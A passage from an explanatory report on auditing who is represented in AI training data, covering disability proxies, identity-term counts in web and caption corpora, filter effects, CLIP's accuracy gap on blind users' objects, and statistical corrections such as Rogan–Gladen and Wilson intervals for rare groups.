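In this town, that means between 0 and 30 recordings, so group B could make up anywhere from 0% to 50% of the remaining data. In a town where 95 of the 100 speakers belong to B, the filter must have kept between 55 and 60 of them, so B makes up at least 92% of the remaining data. The bounds are narrow only where almost all or almost none of the speakers belong to B, or where the filter keeps almost everything or almost nothing.

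Kallus and colleagues tried the approach on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income to link them to race. The ranges for the gaps in approval rates all contained the true value, but they were wide and all included zero. Sampling error was small, so more applications would hardly have narrowed them. A second test, on 4,891 patients who took the blood thinner warfarin, used genetic variants that are closely related to both ancestry and dose. The range in this test excluded zero, showing that among patients who needed a high dose, the dosing formula was less likely to recommend one for Asian patients than for others.

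Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, simulated 25,000 cases with three yes-or-no variables. The bounds always contained the true gap between two groups, but on average they were 57 percentage points wide. The average of all the possible values was almost exactly right across the simulations because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. An auditor has only one dataset, however, and the error in a single case was typically around 15 points. Wide bounds can still show whether a disparity crosses a threshold. In one test on a well-known US income dataset, every possible ratio between the two sexes' rates of favourable predictions was below 0.8, the level that US employment regulators treat as a warning sign.

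### Why disability has no surname table

BISG works because families pass on surnames and racial identity together, and because American neighbourhoods are segregated by race. Disability is less closely tied to surname and neighbourhood. Some conditions run in families, but many begin with an accident, an illness or old age, and relatives with the same surname usually differ in whether they are disabled. Disabled people also live in every kind of neighbourhood, often with people who are not disabled.

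The American Community Survey publishes disability rates by area, so an analyst could estimate how many contributors are disabled from place alone. Suppose 15% of a town's residents are disabled and 1,000 of the town's residents contribute to a speech dataset. Each contributor would get a 15% probability of being disabled, and adding these probabilities would give an estimate of 150 disabled contributors. But the estimate would be 150 whether the project had recruited 300 disabled people or none, because the method assumes that contributors are disabled at the town's rate. Adding age would improve the guess for each person but wouldn't solve this problem, because disabled and non-disabled people of the same age in the same town would still get the same probability.

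### Records that might stand in for disability

Inferring disability therefore requires records more closely connected with it, such as records of benefit payments, medical claims (the bills that clinics send to insurers) or the use of assistive technology.

| Proxy | Disabled people it misses | Others it can include |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | People who earn too much to qualify, never applied, were refused, or have moved to an ordinary pension | People who have recovered since the award |
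| Medical claims | Uninsured people, and people who no longer see a doctor about a stable condition, such as lifelong deafness | People whose doctor tested for a condition they did not have, or whose diagnosis barely affects them |
| Assistive technology | People who use none, or whose use the company cannot detect | Hearing people who watch videos with captions |

Each proxy also favours particular disabilities. Benefits records mostly capture conditions that prevent work, and claims records capture those under treatment. Technology records favour people with sensory or motor impairments who are online, but coverage of this group is incomplete because web browsers generally do not report screen-reader use to websites. A dataset could lose most of its contributors with intellectual disabilities without any change in its screen-reader figures.

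A proxy can give a plausible total and still misclassify many people. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patient records, 160 patients are disabled. Claims data flag 90 of them, along with 70 of the other 840. The number of flagged patients, 160, matches the true total, but the claims miss 70 disabled patients, and 44% of the flagged patients are not disabled. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct a total but cannot tell which flags are wrong. A test that used these flags to measure how well a model works for disabled patients would in large part measure how well it works for other people.

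### The harm of a wrong guess and of a right one

If an employer or insurer receives a wrong guess that someone has a disability, that person may lose a job offer or pay more for insurance, and never learn why. More accurate guesses would make this rarer, but they would also more often expose conditions, such as epilepsy or depression, that people had chosen to keep private. Benefit and medical records are sensitive even before anyone links them to a dataset, and the legal limits on health data described earlier apply to them.

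Lockhart and colleagues observe that scholars generally accept not inferring disability from names, and argue that researchers should sometimes refuse to infer race and gender too. Where inference is justified, they recommend publishing only totals and checking them against a survey of the same population. For disability, the organisation that already holds the benefit or medical records could link them to the dataset's contributors, release a count and delete the labels on individuals. The count must not be too small, because if it shows one disabled contributor from a village, neighbours may be able to identify that person.

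## Counting mentions of groups in text and captions

Most web text comes without the names, addresses or benefit records that inference of this kind needs, so analysts usually count how often certain words appear. Such a count can describe a text's topics, the people it is about or its author, and these can all differ on a single page.

Suppose Amina Yusuf, a deaf photographer, writes a web page about Tom Reid, a wheelchair racer. The page says that Reid crashed on a blind corner and gives his race times, but it doesn't mention his wheelchair.

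| Method | What it counts | Result for this page |
|---|---|---|
| List of identity terms | Groups as topics | One match, for "blind" |
| Pronouns | People written about, by gender | "He" |
| Linking names to an encyclopedia | Well-known people written about | Reid, if he has an entry |
| Self-description on the site's "about" page | The author | A deaf photographer, if Yusuf mentions it |

The term list finds a disability where there is none and misses both of the people who have one.

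### Identity terms and pronouns

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its language model of the same name, uses an existing word list called HolisticBias to describe the model's training data. The list comes from *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022) and has nearly 600 terms on 13 demographic axes. Meta published the top terms for only five axes, and disability is not one of them, although the list includes the word "disabled".

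| Axis | Documents with any term on the axis | A leading term, as a share of those documents | The same term, as a share of all documents (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sex | 5.91% | "female", 50.0% | 3.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 6.67% | "gay", 14.8% | 1.0% |
| Nationality | 14.83% | "American", 69.4% | 10.3% |
| Race and ethnicity | 19.51% | "European", 20.7% | 4.0% |
| Religion | 7.93% | "Christian", 33.2% | 2.6% |

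Meta's percentages for single terms are shares of different totals, so they are easy to misread. For example, "Christian" has a higher percentage than "European" but appears in fewer documents.

The 6.67% total for sexual orientation is also odd. Meta lists "gay", "lesbian", "LGBT", "LGBTQ" and "queer" as the top terms, but together they can account for at most 30.2% of the documents on that axis, so at least 69.8% must contain other terms. Meta left "straight" out of the published terms because it has so many other uses. If the word was still counted in the total, much of the 6.67% may come from phrases such as "straight line" and "straight answer".

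Counting pronouns and counting identity terms can give opposite results about which gender is mentioned more. Of the documents that contain a form of "he", "she" or "they", 50.73% have a form of "he" and 28.45% a form of "she", but "female" is more common than "male". Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *ROBBIE*, found the same pattern across several training collections, where "female" appeared in 3.51% of documents on average and "male" in 2.72%. They suggest that writers treat male as the default and mention gender more often when someone departs from it. An analyst who counted only "female" and "male" would conclude that the text mentions women more often than men.

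### Where word lists go wrong

Many words for disability have other senses. "Blind" appears in "double-blind trials" and "window blinds", and "lame" usually describes a weak joke or excuse. Words for other groups can be ambiguous too. "Stud", which is on the HolisticBias list as a gender term, appears in 0.14% of the documents that Esiobu and colleagues counted, compared with 0.18% for "LGBTQ". Many of the documents containing "stud" must be about horses, earrings or timber. Dropping an ambiguous word removes real matches along with the false ones, so a list without "black" will miss most mentions of Black people.

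Other mentions use words not on the list. A school newsletter may refer to "pupils with additional needs", and autistic writers may call themselves "neurodivergent". A search for the phrase "disabled people" misses "people with disabilities". These gaps affect some communities more than others, so a list that works well for blind people may work badly for people with learning disabilities.

Writers also tend to mention a trait only when they think it unusual or relevant. A court report may mention that a witness is deaf but will hardly ever mention that one can hear. A newspaper that quotes a blind accountant about tax will probably not mention that the accountant is blind. Mentions of disability therefore come disproportionately from stories about disability, and counting them gives a poor estimate of how many disabled people the text describes.

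Finally, a list works only in its own language. Meta searched the English part of its data, which was about 90% of the total. A Spanish page about *personas sordas* (deaf people) would match nothing. Translating the list would help, but each translated word has other meanings and euphemisms of its own.

### Counting named people and authors

Linking names to a reference work avoids some of these problems, because the reference work may list a person's gender or origin even if the page does not. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, used software to find people's names in samples of about 103,000 English web documents, then matched the names to 10.8 million people in Wikidata, a public database. An average sample had 128,025 matched mentions, of which 21.5% were of women. The method counts only people with an entry, so it misses private individuals such as a neighbour,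 a patient or a village teacher. Stranisci and Hardmeier also note that their sources contain more men than women and more Westerners than people from post-colonial countries.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studies website authors using the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, each paired with another page from the same site. About 2.6 million of the sites belonged to individuals and the rest to organisations. Lucy and colleagues trained a model to recognise statements such as "I am a designer", because searching for job titles would have produced many errors. For example, an "about" page that mentions a customer is rarely by someone whose role is "customer". The model found at least one role on 77.7% of the individuals' pages.

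They chose not to measure race or gender because people state these less often on these pages and software could easily get them wrong. The same objection applies to disability. A deaf photographer may see no reason to tell clients she is deaf, so statements about disability, like answers on a form, are often missing not at random.

### How filters change the counts

Developers rarely train a model on raw web text. They first remove pages that seem offensive, badly written or in the wrong language, and this filtering changes which groups appear in the remaining text.

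*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a large English text collection whose makers removed every page containing any word on a blocklist of "bad" words. This cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%, but it removed 21% of the text. Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word, and the discarded pages were on average more than three times as long as the others.

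Only 31% of a sample of discarded documents belonged to clusters that were mainly sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science or law. Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns covering gender identity, sexual orientation, race and religion, but not disability. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were the most likely to be discarded. The researchers read a small sample of these discarded documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive.

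Dodge and colleagues also looked at who wrote the documents. They thought guessing each author's identity was unethical and impractical, so they used a model that labels dialects. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The final collection was only 0.07% African American English. The removal rate implies that the share before the blocklist was about 0.11%, so most of the shortage must have another cause. The dialect model may be partly responsible, because it was trained on tweets and may not recognise dialects in longer, more formal writing.

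Quality filters can remove some groups' pages more often than others'. Lucy and colleagues tested a classifier that gives higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. Discarding the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages would remove 33% of those from home inspectors' sites. Some filters meant to keep only English were also more likely to remove pages by people outside the main English-speaking countries. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because product names, foreign place names and bilingual text lower a page's English score.

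A filter can remove mentions of one group at a much higher rate than mentions of another and still barely change each group's share of the total. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, a list of sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Women's share of all mentions, calculated from their full results, fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%. A quality filter removed far more text, and a larger proportion of the mentions of men than of women, which raised women's share to 24.7%. The overall share doesn't show which women were removed. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, though it was not among the most common in the unfiltered text.

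*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit by some of the same researchers, reports results for sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among these, the list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged 3.5% and 5.7%, respectively. These percentages don't measure the share of all sentences about each group that would be removed. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged, but the sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed.

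Captions go through filters too. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined the use of CLIP, the picture-and-text model described earlier, to select image–caption pairs. The filter disproportionately excluded data linked to LGBTQ+ identities, women and non-Western regions, and often removed more from groups already scarce. The filter may also discard correctly captioned pictures of things CLIP does not recognise, such as equipment for blind people.

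### Braille displays and guide canes in captions

In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) measured how often captions mention such equipment in LAION-400M (whose images Girrbach and colleagues later audited), LAION-2B and DataComp-1B.

Massiceti and colleagues took their list of objects from ORBIT, a set of videos that blind and low-vision people recorded on their phones. It has 55 "disability objects", which assist blind people, and 431 others, such as keys. They grouped similar objects into kinds and gave each kind two names. After early trials, they increased this to 15 names for each kind of disability object, which produced 222 synonyms for disability objects and 312 for the rest. Software then extracted phrases naming physical objects from the captions and searched those phrases for each synonym.

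The published result is that disability objects appear 16 to 17 times less often. This ratio is calculated per synonym and depends heavily on the choice of denominator.

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | DataComp-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of disability objects | 18,326 | 70,939 | 48,672 |
| Mentions of other objects | 425,046 | 1,550,043 | 1,126,356 |
| Ratio of the two counts | 23.2 | 21.9 | 23.1 |
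| Ratio per synonym, as published | 16.8 | 15.6 | 16.5 |
| Ratio per synonym, recalculated | 16.5 | 15.5 | 16.5 |
| Ratio per object in ORBIT (55 and 431) | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Ratio per kind of object (about 15 and 156, inferred from the synonyms) | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Dividing by the number of synonyms makes disability objects look rarer because they have many more names on the list. A name that nobody uses adds nothing to the count but still lowers the average. If Massiceti and colleagues had left out the ten least-used names for each kind of disability object, the count might hardly have changed, but the ratio would have fallen from about 16 to between 5 and 6. The true ratio per kind of object is likely higher than 2, because everyday objects had only two names each and the search probably missed many mentions of them.

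The software may also have counted each different phrase only once, however many captions contained it. LAION-2B has 7.1 times as many object phrases as LAION-400M, but only 3.8 times as many different ones. The increase in counted mentions is close to the second figure, at 3.9 times for disability objects and 3.6 times for other objects. DataComp-1B shows a similar pattern. If the software counted this way, the ratios compare the variety of phrases, not how often they occur. Disability objects score lower than other objects on every version of the measure, but "16 to 17 times" is not a reliable estimate of the gap.

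Massiceti and colleagues then tested 25 versions of CLIP on frames from the ORBIT videos. Each version had to choose an object's correct name from 20 options, without any example pictures.

| Type of object | Object alone | Object among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Used only by blind people | 36.5% | 22.6% |
| All disability objects | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Other objects | 58.9% | 50.9% |

The accuracy gap between disability objects and other objects was 17.1 points when the object was alone and 25.1 points in a cluttered scene, an average of 21.1. Larger training sets, up to 3.8 billion pairs, raised accuracy for both types, but the gap stayed about the same. The captions may help explain this, since those in the larger collections had almost the same imbalance as those in the smaller one.

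Another experiment partly supports that explanation. When the researchers gave CLIP five example pictures of each object instead of its name, accuracy on objects shown alone rose to 86.2% for disability objects and 88.3% for others. CLIP could evidently tell the objects apart by sight but had trouble connecting them with their names, as one would expect if it had seen few captions that name them. In cluttered scenes, however, a gap of 14.6 points remained. The study did not test the explanation directly by training a model on extra captions. All these versions of CLIP date from 2023 or earlier, so current models may do better.

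The same weakness appeared in DALL-E 2, an image generator that relies on CLIP. It drew the right object in 74 of 80 pictures of everyday objects but only 18 of 80 pictures of disability objects. For "guide cane", it produced ordinary walking sticks.

These figures don't measure how many disabled people are in the data. A caption from a shop selling guide canes is counted even though it shows no one, and a portrait of a blind singer without equipment is missed. The list of disability objects also includes dog collars, most of which belong to pets. Because ORBIT's contributors are blind or have low vision, the study doesn't show how often captions mention hearing aids, wheelchairs or communication boards.

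### When a mention count is useful

Counting mentions works well when the words themselves matter. A model that learns from captions can connect "Braille display" with a picture only if some captions use that name or a similar one, so the number of such captions is directly relevant. Very low counts are also informative if the list of search terms covers the usual names. False matches can only raise a count, so if "blind" and its synonyms hardly appear, the text in that language rarely discusses blind people.

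Counts are also useful for comparing two versions of a collection if, as with image labels, the errors are similar in both. A filter can make the errors differ by removing some uses of a word more than others. Most of the discarded C4 pages that mentioned "lesbian" were offensive or sexual, so the drop in the word's count overstates the loss of ordinary writing about lesbians.

Counts are much less useful for predicting how a model will treat a group. Esiobu and colleagues found no strong evidence that bias in models directly follows the frequency of terms in their training data. How the text describes a group may matter more than how often it mentions the group. For example, a developer who doubled the mentions of disabled people by adding stories that present them as pitiable or heroic could make a model worse.

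## Correcting a count for labelling errors when the group is rare

An analyst who knows how often a labelling method makes mistakes can correct its total without finding out which labels are wrong. For a rare group, however, a small error in the estimate of the method's specificity can make the corrected total badly wrong.

### Why a rare group looks too large

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 photographs of one person each, and 1,000 of them show a wheelchair user, a prevalence of 1%. A classifier detects wheelchair users with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. It correctly marks 800 of the 1,000 and wrongly marks 3% of the other 99,000, or 2,970. In total it marks 3,770 photographs, or 3.77% of the dataset, and only about one in five of those shows a wheelchair user.

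The false marks outnumber the correct ones because there are 99 other people for every wheelchair user. Statisticians call this a *base-rate effect*. If the group were more common, a much larger share of the same classifier's marks would be correct.

| True share (illustrative) | Share the classifier marks | Marked records that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.5% | 96% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 75% |
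| 1% | 3.77% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 3.08% | 3% |
| 0% | 3.00% | None |

This classifier marks too few people if the group's true share is above about 13%, and too many if it is below. At the bottom of the table, the marked share differs by only 0.77 percentage points between a dataset with 1,000 wheelchair users and one with none.

A low base rate also distorts tests of how well a model works for the group. Suppose a captioning model correctly describes 60% of wheelchair users' photographs and 90% of everyone else's, and only one in five photographs that the classifier marks as showing a wheelchair user actually does. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the captioning model will correctly describe about 84% of the marked photographs and 90% of the unmarked ones, so the measured gap will be 6 points instead of 30.

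### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The marked share is made up of correctly marked members and wrongly marked non-members. With m for the marked share, π for the true share, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity:

m = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

m = (Se + Sp − 1) × π + (1 − Sp)

and solving for π gives

π = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0377 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0077 / 0.77, which is exactly 1%.

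Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the researchers who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The numerator is the marked share minus the 3% that the classifier would mark if the group were absent. The denominator is the rate at which it marks members (80%) minus the rate at which it marks non-members (3%). If those two rates were equal, the denominator would be zero and the labels would provide no information about the group's size.

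### Half a point of specificity

The formula gave the right answer because the error rates were correct. Suppose the analyst believes the specificity is 97%, but it is actually slightly higher or lower. The true share of wheelchair users is 1% in every row below.

| Actual specificity (illustrative) | Share the classifier marks | Corrected share, assuming 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | 4.27% | 1.6% |
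| 97% | 3.77% | 1.0% |
| 98% | 2.78% | −0.3% |

In the last row, the classifier makes fewer false marks than the analyst assumes, so the formula subtracts too many and gives an impossible result. An error in sensitivity matters far less here. If the classifier found only 75% of wheelchair users instead of the assumed 80%, the corrected share would be 0.94%.

Analysts usually estimate both rates from *validation data*, records for which they know the true group. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026), give the variance of the corrected share as

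[m(1 − m)/n + Se(1 − Se)π²/v₁ + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − π)²/v₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of records the classifier labelled, v₁ the number of members in the validation data and v₀ the number of non-members. Suppose the validation data contain 200 wheelchair users and 1,000 other people. Taken separately, the three terms would give 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.15, ±0.07 and ±1.4 percentage points. The second term is small because it contains the square of the prevalence. The corrected share of 1% therefore has an interval from below zero to about 2.4%. Running the classifier on another million photographs would barely narrow it. Reducing the third term to ±0.2 points would take about 46,000 confirmed non-members.

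Validation sets can be very small in practice. Edwards and colleagues corrected the results of a rapid HIV test taken by 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive. They took the test's specificity from a study in which it was right about 31 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% if that study had found no false positives, and below zero if it had found two.

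A survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had a similar problem in April 2020. Of 3,330 residents, 50 tested positive, or 1.5%. Ignoring test errors, the 95% confidence interval is 1.11% to 1.97%, according to *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020). The survey's researchers first reported a range of 2.5% to 4.2%, after adjusting for test errors and for differences between their sample and the county's population. But their evidence for the test's specificity was 399 correct results from 401 people without antibodies. That result is compatible with a specificity of 98.5%, at which about 50 people would test positive even if nobody had antibodies. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, allowed for this uncertainty and got a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8%.

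Analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did so when correcting the output of a classifier that looked for similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier was right about 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so if it marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the corrected share became zero. This avoids an impossible number, but in the last row of the table above, the analyst would report no wheelchair users in a dataset with 1,000 of them. A corrected zero therefore needs an interval. The same study calculated its intervals by resampling the papers 10,000 times, drawing a new sensitivity and specificity each time, and applying the formula to each set of values.

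### Several groups at once

A classifier that chooses among several groups has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often it gives each label to members of each group. Suppose a second classifier sorts photographs by the equipment they show, and nobody uses both a wheelchair and a white cane.

| True group (illustrative) | True share | Labelled "wheelchair" | Labelled "white cane" | Labelled "neither" |
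|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 2% | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| White cane users | 1% | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| Everyone else | 97% | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| All photographs | 100% | 2.82% | 2.58% | 94.60% |

Someone who counted the labels would conclude that canes are almost as common as wheelchairs, when they are half as common. To correct the count, the analyst writes one equation for each label. For "white cane", with w, c and e for the three true shares, it is

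0.02w + 0.60c + 0.02e = 0.0258

Solving the three equations together gives the true shares of 2%, 1% and 97%. In matrix notation, q = Mp and so p = M⁻¹q, where q is the list of labelled shares, p is the list of true shares, and M is the table of error rates with a column for each true group. With two groups, this is the Rogan–Gladen correction. The method fails if the classifier assigns each label at the same rate in two of the groups, because many combinations of true shares would then produce the same labelled shares.

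Estimates from the larger table are just as sensitive to small errors in the rates. If the classifier actually labels 2.5% of "everyone else" as white cane users, but the analyst still uses 2%, the estimate for cane users rises from 1% to 1.8%. The analyst also has to measure many more error rates, at least 42 for seven groups, the number in the LAION-400M audit. The rates for a small group have to be measured on its few members in the validation data.

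### Estimating shares instead of labels

Computer scientists call the task of estimating group shares in unlabelled data *quantification*. The estimated shares can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong, as long as the errors balance out or the method corrects for them. The simplest method, *classify and count*, counts the labels a classifier assigns. *Adjusted classify and count* applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to that count.

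Some researchers have tried to avoid the correction by training classifiers specifically to give good counts. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) describes conflicting results: corrected counts did better in some studies, and specially trained classifiers did at least as well in others. One difficulty is that errors that cancel at one prevalence do not cancel at another. A classifier that misses 200 of 1,000 members and wrongly marks 200 of 99,000 other people gives a perfect count at a prevalence of 1%. At a prevalence of 5%, the same error rates would give an estimate of 4.2%.

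A method called SLD adjusts the classifier's probabilities to the dataset being measured. Its first estimate of the group's share is the share in the classifier's training data. It then replaces that estimate with the average of the probabilities the classifier gives to the new records, recalculates every probability to fit the new estimate, and repeats the averaging and recalculation until the estimate settles. The recalculation can change a probability substantially. If half of the classifier's training examples were members of the group, a record that the classifier rates 80% likely to be a member is only about 4% likely to be one in a dataset where the group's share is 1%.

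Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, compared such methods in more than 700,000 estimates. They estimated how much more often a model gives a favourable prediction to one group than to another when only a separate sample of people has group labels. They used sex as the attribute in a US income survey and a dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers, and race in the COMPAS criminal justice records.

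One set of tests changed the groups' shares so that the data no longer matched the labelled sample. Another kept the sample matched to the data but used samples as small as 1,000 people. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Shares changed: income | Shares changed: COMPAS | Shares changed: credit | Sample size varied: income | Sample size varied: COMPAS | Sample size varied: credit |
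|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the labels | 38.2 | 54.1 | 34.5 | 12.0 | 35.3 | 17.7 |
| Add up the probabilities | 29.9 | 33.7 | 32.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 10.3 | 49.5 | 34.1 | 8.3 | 38.1 | 33.7 |
| SLD | 5.5 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Assume the sample's shares | 39.7 | 34.9 | 33.4 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

When the shares changed, the Rogan–Gladen correction greatly improved on label counts in the income data but barely helped in the other two datasets, where the available information predicted the attribute less well. When the sample matched the data, the correction was worse than no correction in two of the three datasets because it relied on error rates estimated from too few people. Adding up probabilities did very well in those tests, but so did assuming that the shares were the same as in the sample, which was true by design. Fabris and colleagues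 recommend SLD, especially when nobody has studied how the data differ from the labelled sample.

The results are less informative about rare groups because the smaller group made up at least 32% of each original dataset. Errors in specificity therefore had a much smaller effect than they would at a prevalence of 1%.

Fabris and colleagues also see quantification as a way to protect privacy. One of their methods, a version of the correction that uses probabilities, estimated group shares well even where its underlying classifier was sometimes worse than chance at labelling individuals. However, this was in tests with large changes in the groups' shares, and the same classifier may label people quite accurately in other data. The researchers leave firm privacy guarantees to future work. They also point out that methods can be repurposed. The surname method described earlier was meant to estimate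 health care disparities between groups, but authorities later used it to identify individuals who might be owed money in car-loan settlements.

### When error rates do not carry over

All these corrections assume that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in the dataset as in the validation data. This is reasonable if the group's share differs between the two but the characteristics of members and non-members do not, a situation researchers call *prior probability shift*.

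The validation data and the dataset being measured often contain different kinds of records too. Suppose the wheelchair classifier wrongly marks 1% of non-members in street photographs and 7% in hospital photographs, where it confuses beds and trolleys with wheelchairs. If a third of the non-members in the validation data come from hospitals, the measured specificity is 97%. The following datasets all have a true share of 1%.

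| Dataset (illustrative) | Share the classifier marks | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| One-third hospital photographs | 3.77% | 1.0% |
| Half hospital photographs | 4.76% | 2.3% |
| Street photographs only | 1.79% | −1.6% |

A larger validation set with the same mix would make the wrong answers look more precise. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, tested quantification methods on three kinds of change: in the groups' shares, in the kinds of records, and in the relationship between records and groups. Many methods that handled changes in the groups' shares well did not handle the other kinds, and none handled all the changes tested.

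The Santa Clara survey shows how much assumptions about variation in a test's error rates can matter. Its researchers later gathered 13 studies of the test's specificity and three of its sensitivity, and pooled them as if the rates were constant. Gelman and Carpenter note that the results were too inconsistent for that. When they let the rates vary freely from study to study, the 95% interval for prevalence ran from 0% to 16%, because three studies are too few to estimate well how much sensitivity varies. Assuming that the rates vary only moderately narrowed the interval to 0.1% to 2.1% without any new data.

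Error rates also depend on which people the validation study includes. *The validity of the claims-based definition of rheumatoid arthritis* tested rules for finding patients with this joint disease in the claims records of 64 Japanese hospitals. When the researchers included 39 patients who received care for the disease at a different hospital, sensitivity was 17.7% to 31.9% lower, depending on the rule. A developer who uses medical claims to count disabled people in a dataset could likewise overestimate sensitivity if the validation study leaves out such patients. *Guidance of development, validation, and evaluation of algorithms for populating health status* advises researchers to consider retesting such rules in each new setting.

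The best protection against bias is to draw the validation records at random from the dataset itself. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) found that the correction then has little bias even if error rates vary between kinds of people. With any other validation sample, the analyst has to model that variation.

### Checking marked and unmarked records by hand

If the analyst can draw records at random from the dataset and check them, there is a more direct method that needs neither sensitivity nor specificity. The classifier first divides the dataset into marked and unmarked records. People then check a random sample from each part, and the analyst calculates

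estimated members = (marked records × share found in the marked sample) + (unmarked records × share found in the unmarked sample)

Walter observes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results* that researchers usually confirm results only for people who test positive. In the wheelchair example, someone who checked all 3,770 marked photographs would find 800 wheelchair users and might report a share of 0.8%. They would miss the other 200, who are in the 96,230 unmarked photographs, about one in every 480.

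A check of 2,000 unmarked photographs would find about four missed wheelchair users. Each checked photograph stands for 48 unmarked ones, so four would give an estimate of 192 missed wheelchair users and a total of 992, close to the true 1,000. But finding four in 2,000 is consistent with anywhere from about 50 to 490 missed people, so the total share of wheelchair users could be between about 0.85% and 1.3%. This range is still far narrower than the interval from the Rogan–Gladen correction with 1,000 non-members, though getting it takes more checking.

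How the analyst divides the work makes a difference. All three plans below involve 5,770 checks.

| Plan (illustrative) | Approximate 95% interval around 1% |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole dataset | ±0.25 points |
| All 3,770 marked records and 2,000 unmarked | ±0.19 points |
| 1,500 marked records and 4,270 unmarked | ±0.14 points |

The last plan works best because most of the uncertainty is about members the classifier missed. Checking only a few unmarked records can give false reassurance. A sample of 500 would contain no wheelchair users about a third of the time, and even if it contained none, there could still be nearly 600 among the remaining unmarked records.

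The checkers' errors matter most in the unmarked sample. If they wrongly mark just 0.2% of the people in it as wheelchair users, they will add about four people to the four real wheelchair users and double the estimate of how many were missed. A second person should therefore check each apparent wheelchair user found in this sample. For disabilities that a photograph does not show, the dataset's makers should ask the people in both samples whether they have them, if they can still be contacted.

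## Small groups and combinations of groups

Even when every label is correct, an estimate for a small group can be far off, because the number of its members in a sample varies by chance. Suppose an auditor draws 2,000 people at random from a collection of several million, and 20 of them report that they are deaf. The estimated share is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65% to 1.54%. The true share could easily be a third lower than the estimate or 50% higher.

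If the 2,000 people are the whole dataset, the 1% figure is exact. Chance still matters when someone uses those 20 people to predict anything beyond them, such as how often a model will fail for deaf users.

The interval for the deaf group is narrow in percentage points. A group that makes up half of the same sample has an interval about five times as wide, from 47.8% to 52.2%. But relative to the group's size, the error is only about 4% for the larger group, compared with up to 54% for the deaf group. For a rare group, the typical relative error is about 1/√x, where x is the number of members in the sample. This is 22% for 20 members, 10% for 100 and 5% for 400, so halving the error requires a sample four times as large.

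### Choosing the right interval

The usual textbook interval for a share p̂ in a sample of n people is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

It works badly for rare groups. The *Wilson interval* does better. With z = 1.96, it is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Members in a sample of 2,000 (illustrative) | Share | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.19% |
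| 1 | 0.05% | −0.05% to 0.15% | 0.01% to 0.28% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.03% to 0.47% | 0.11% to 0.58% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.56% to 1.44% | 0.65% to 1.54% |
| 200 | 10% | 8.7% to 11.3% | 8.8% to 11.4% |

A sample without any members gives a textbook interval with no width at all, as if the group's absence were certain.

A larger sample does not reliably fix this. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often the textbook interval contains a true share of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time for samples of 591 people, but only 79.2% of the time for samples of 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one member of the group, which occur about 15% of the time. The interval for such a sample ends at 0.5006% with 591 people, just above the true share, and at 0.4997% with 592, just below it.

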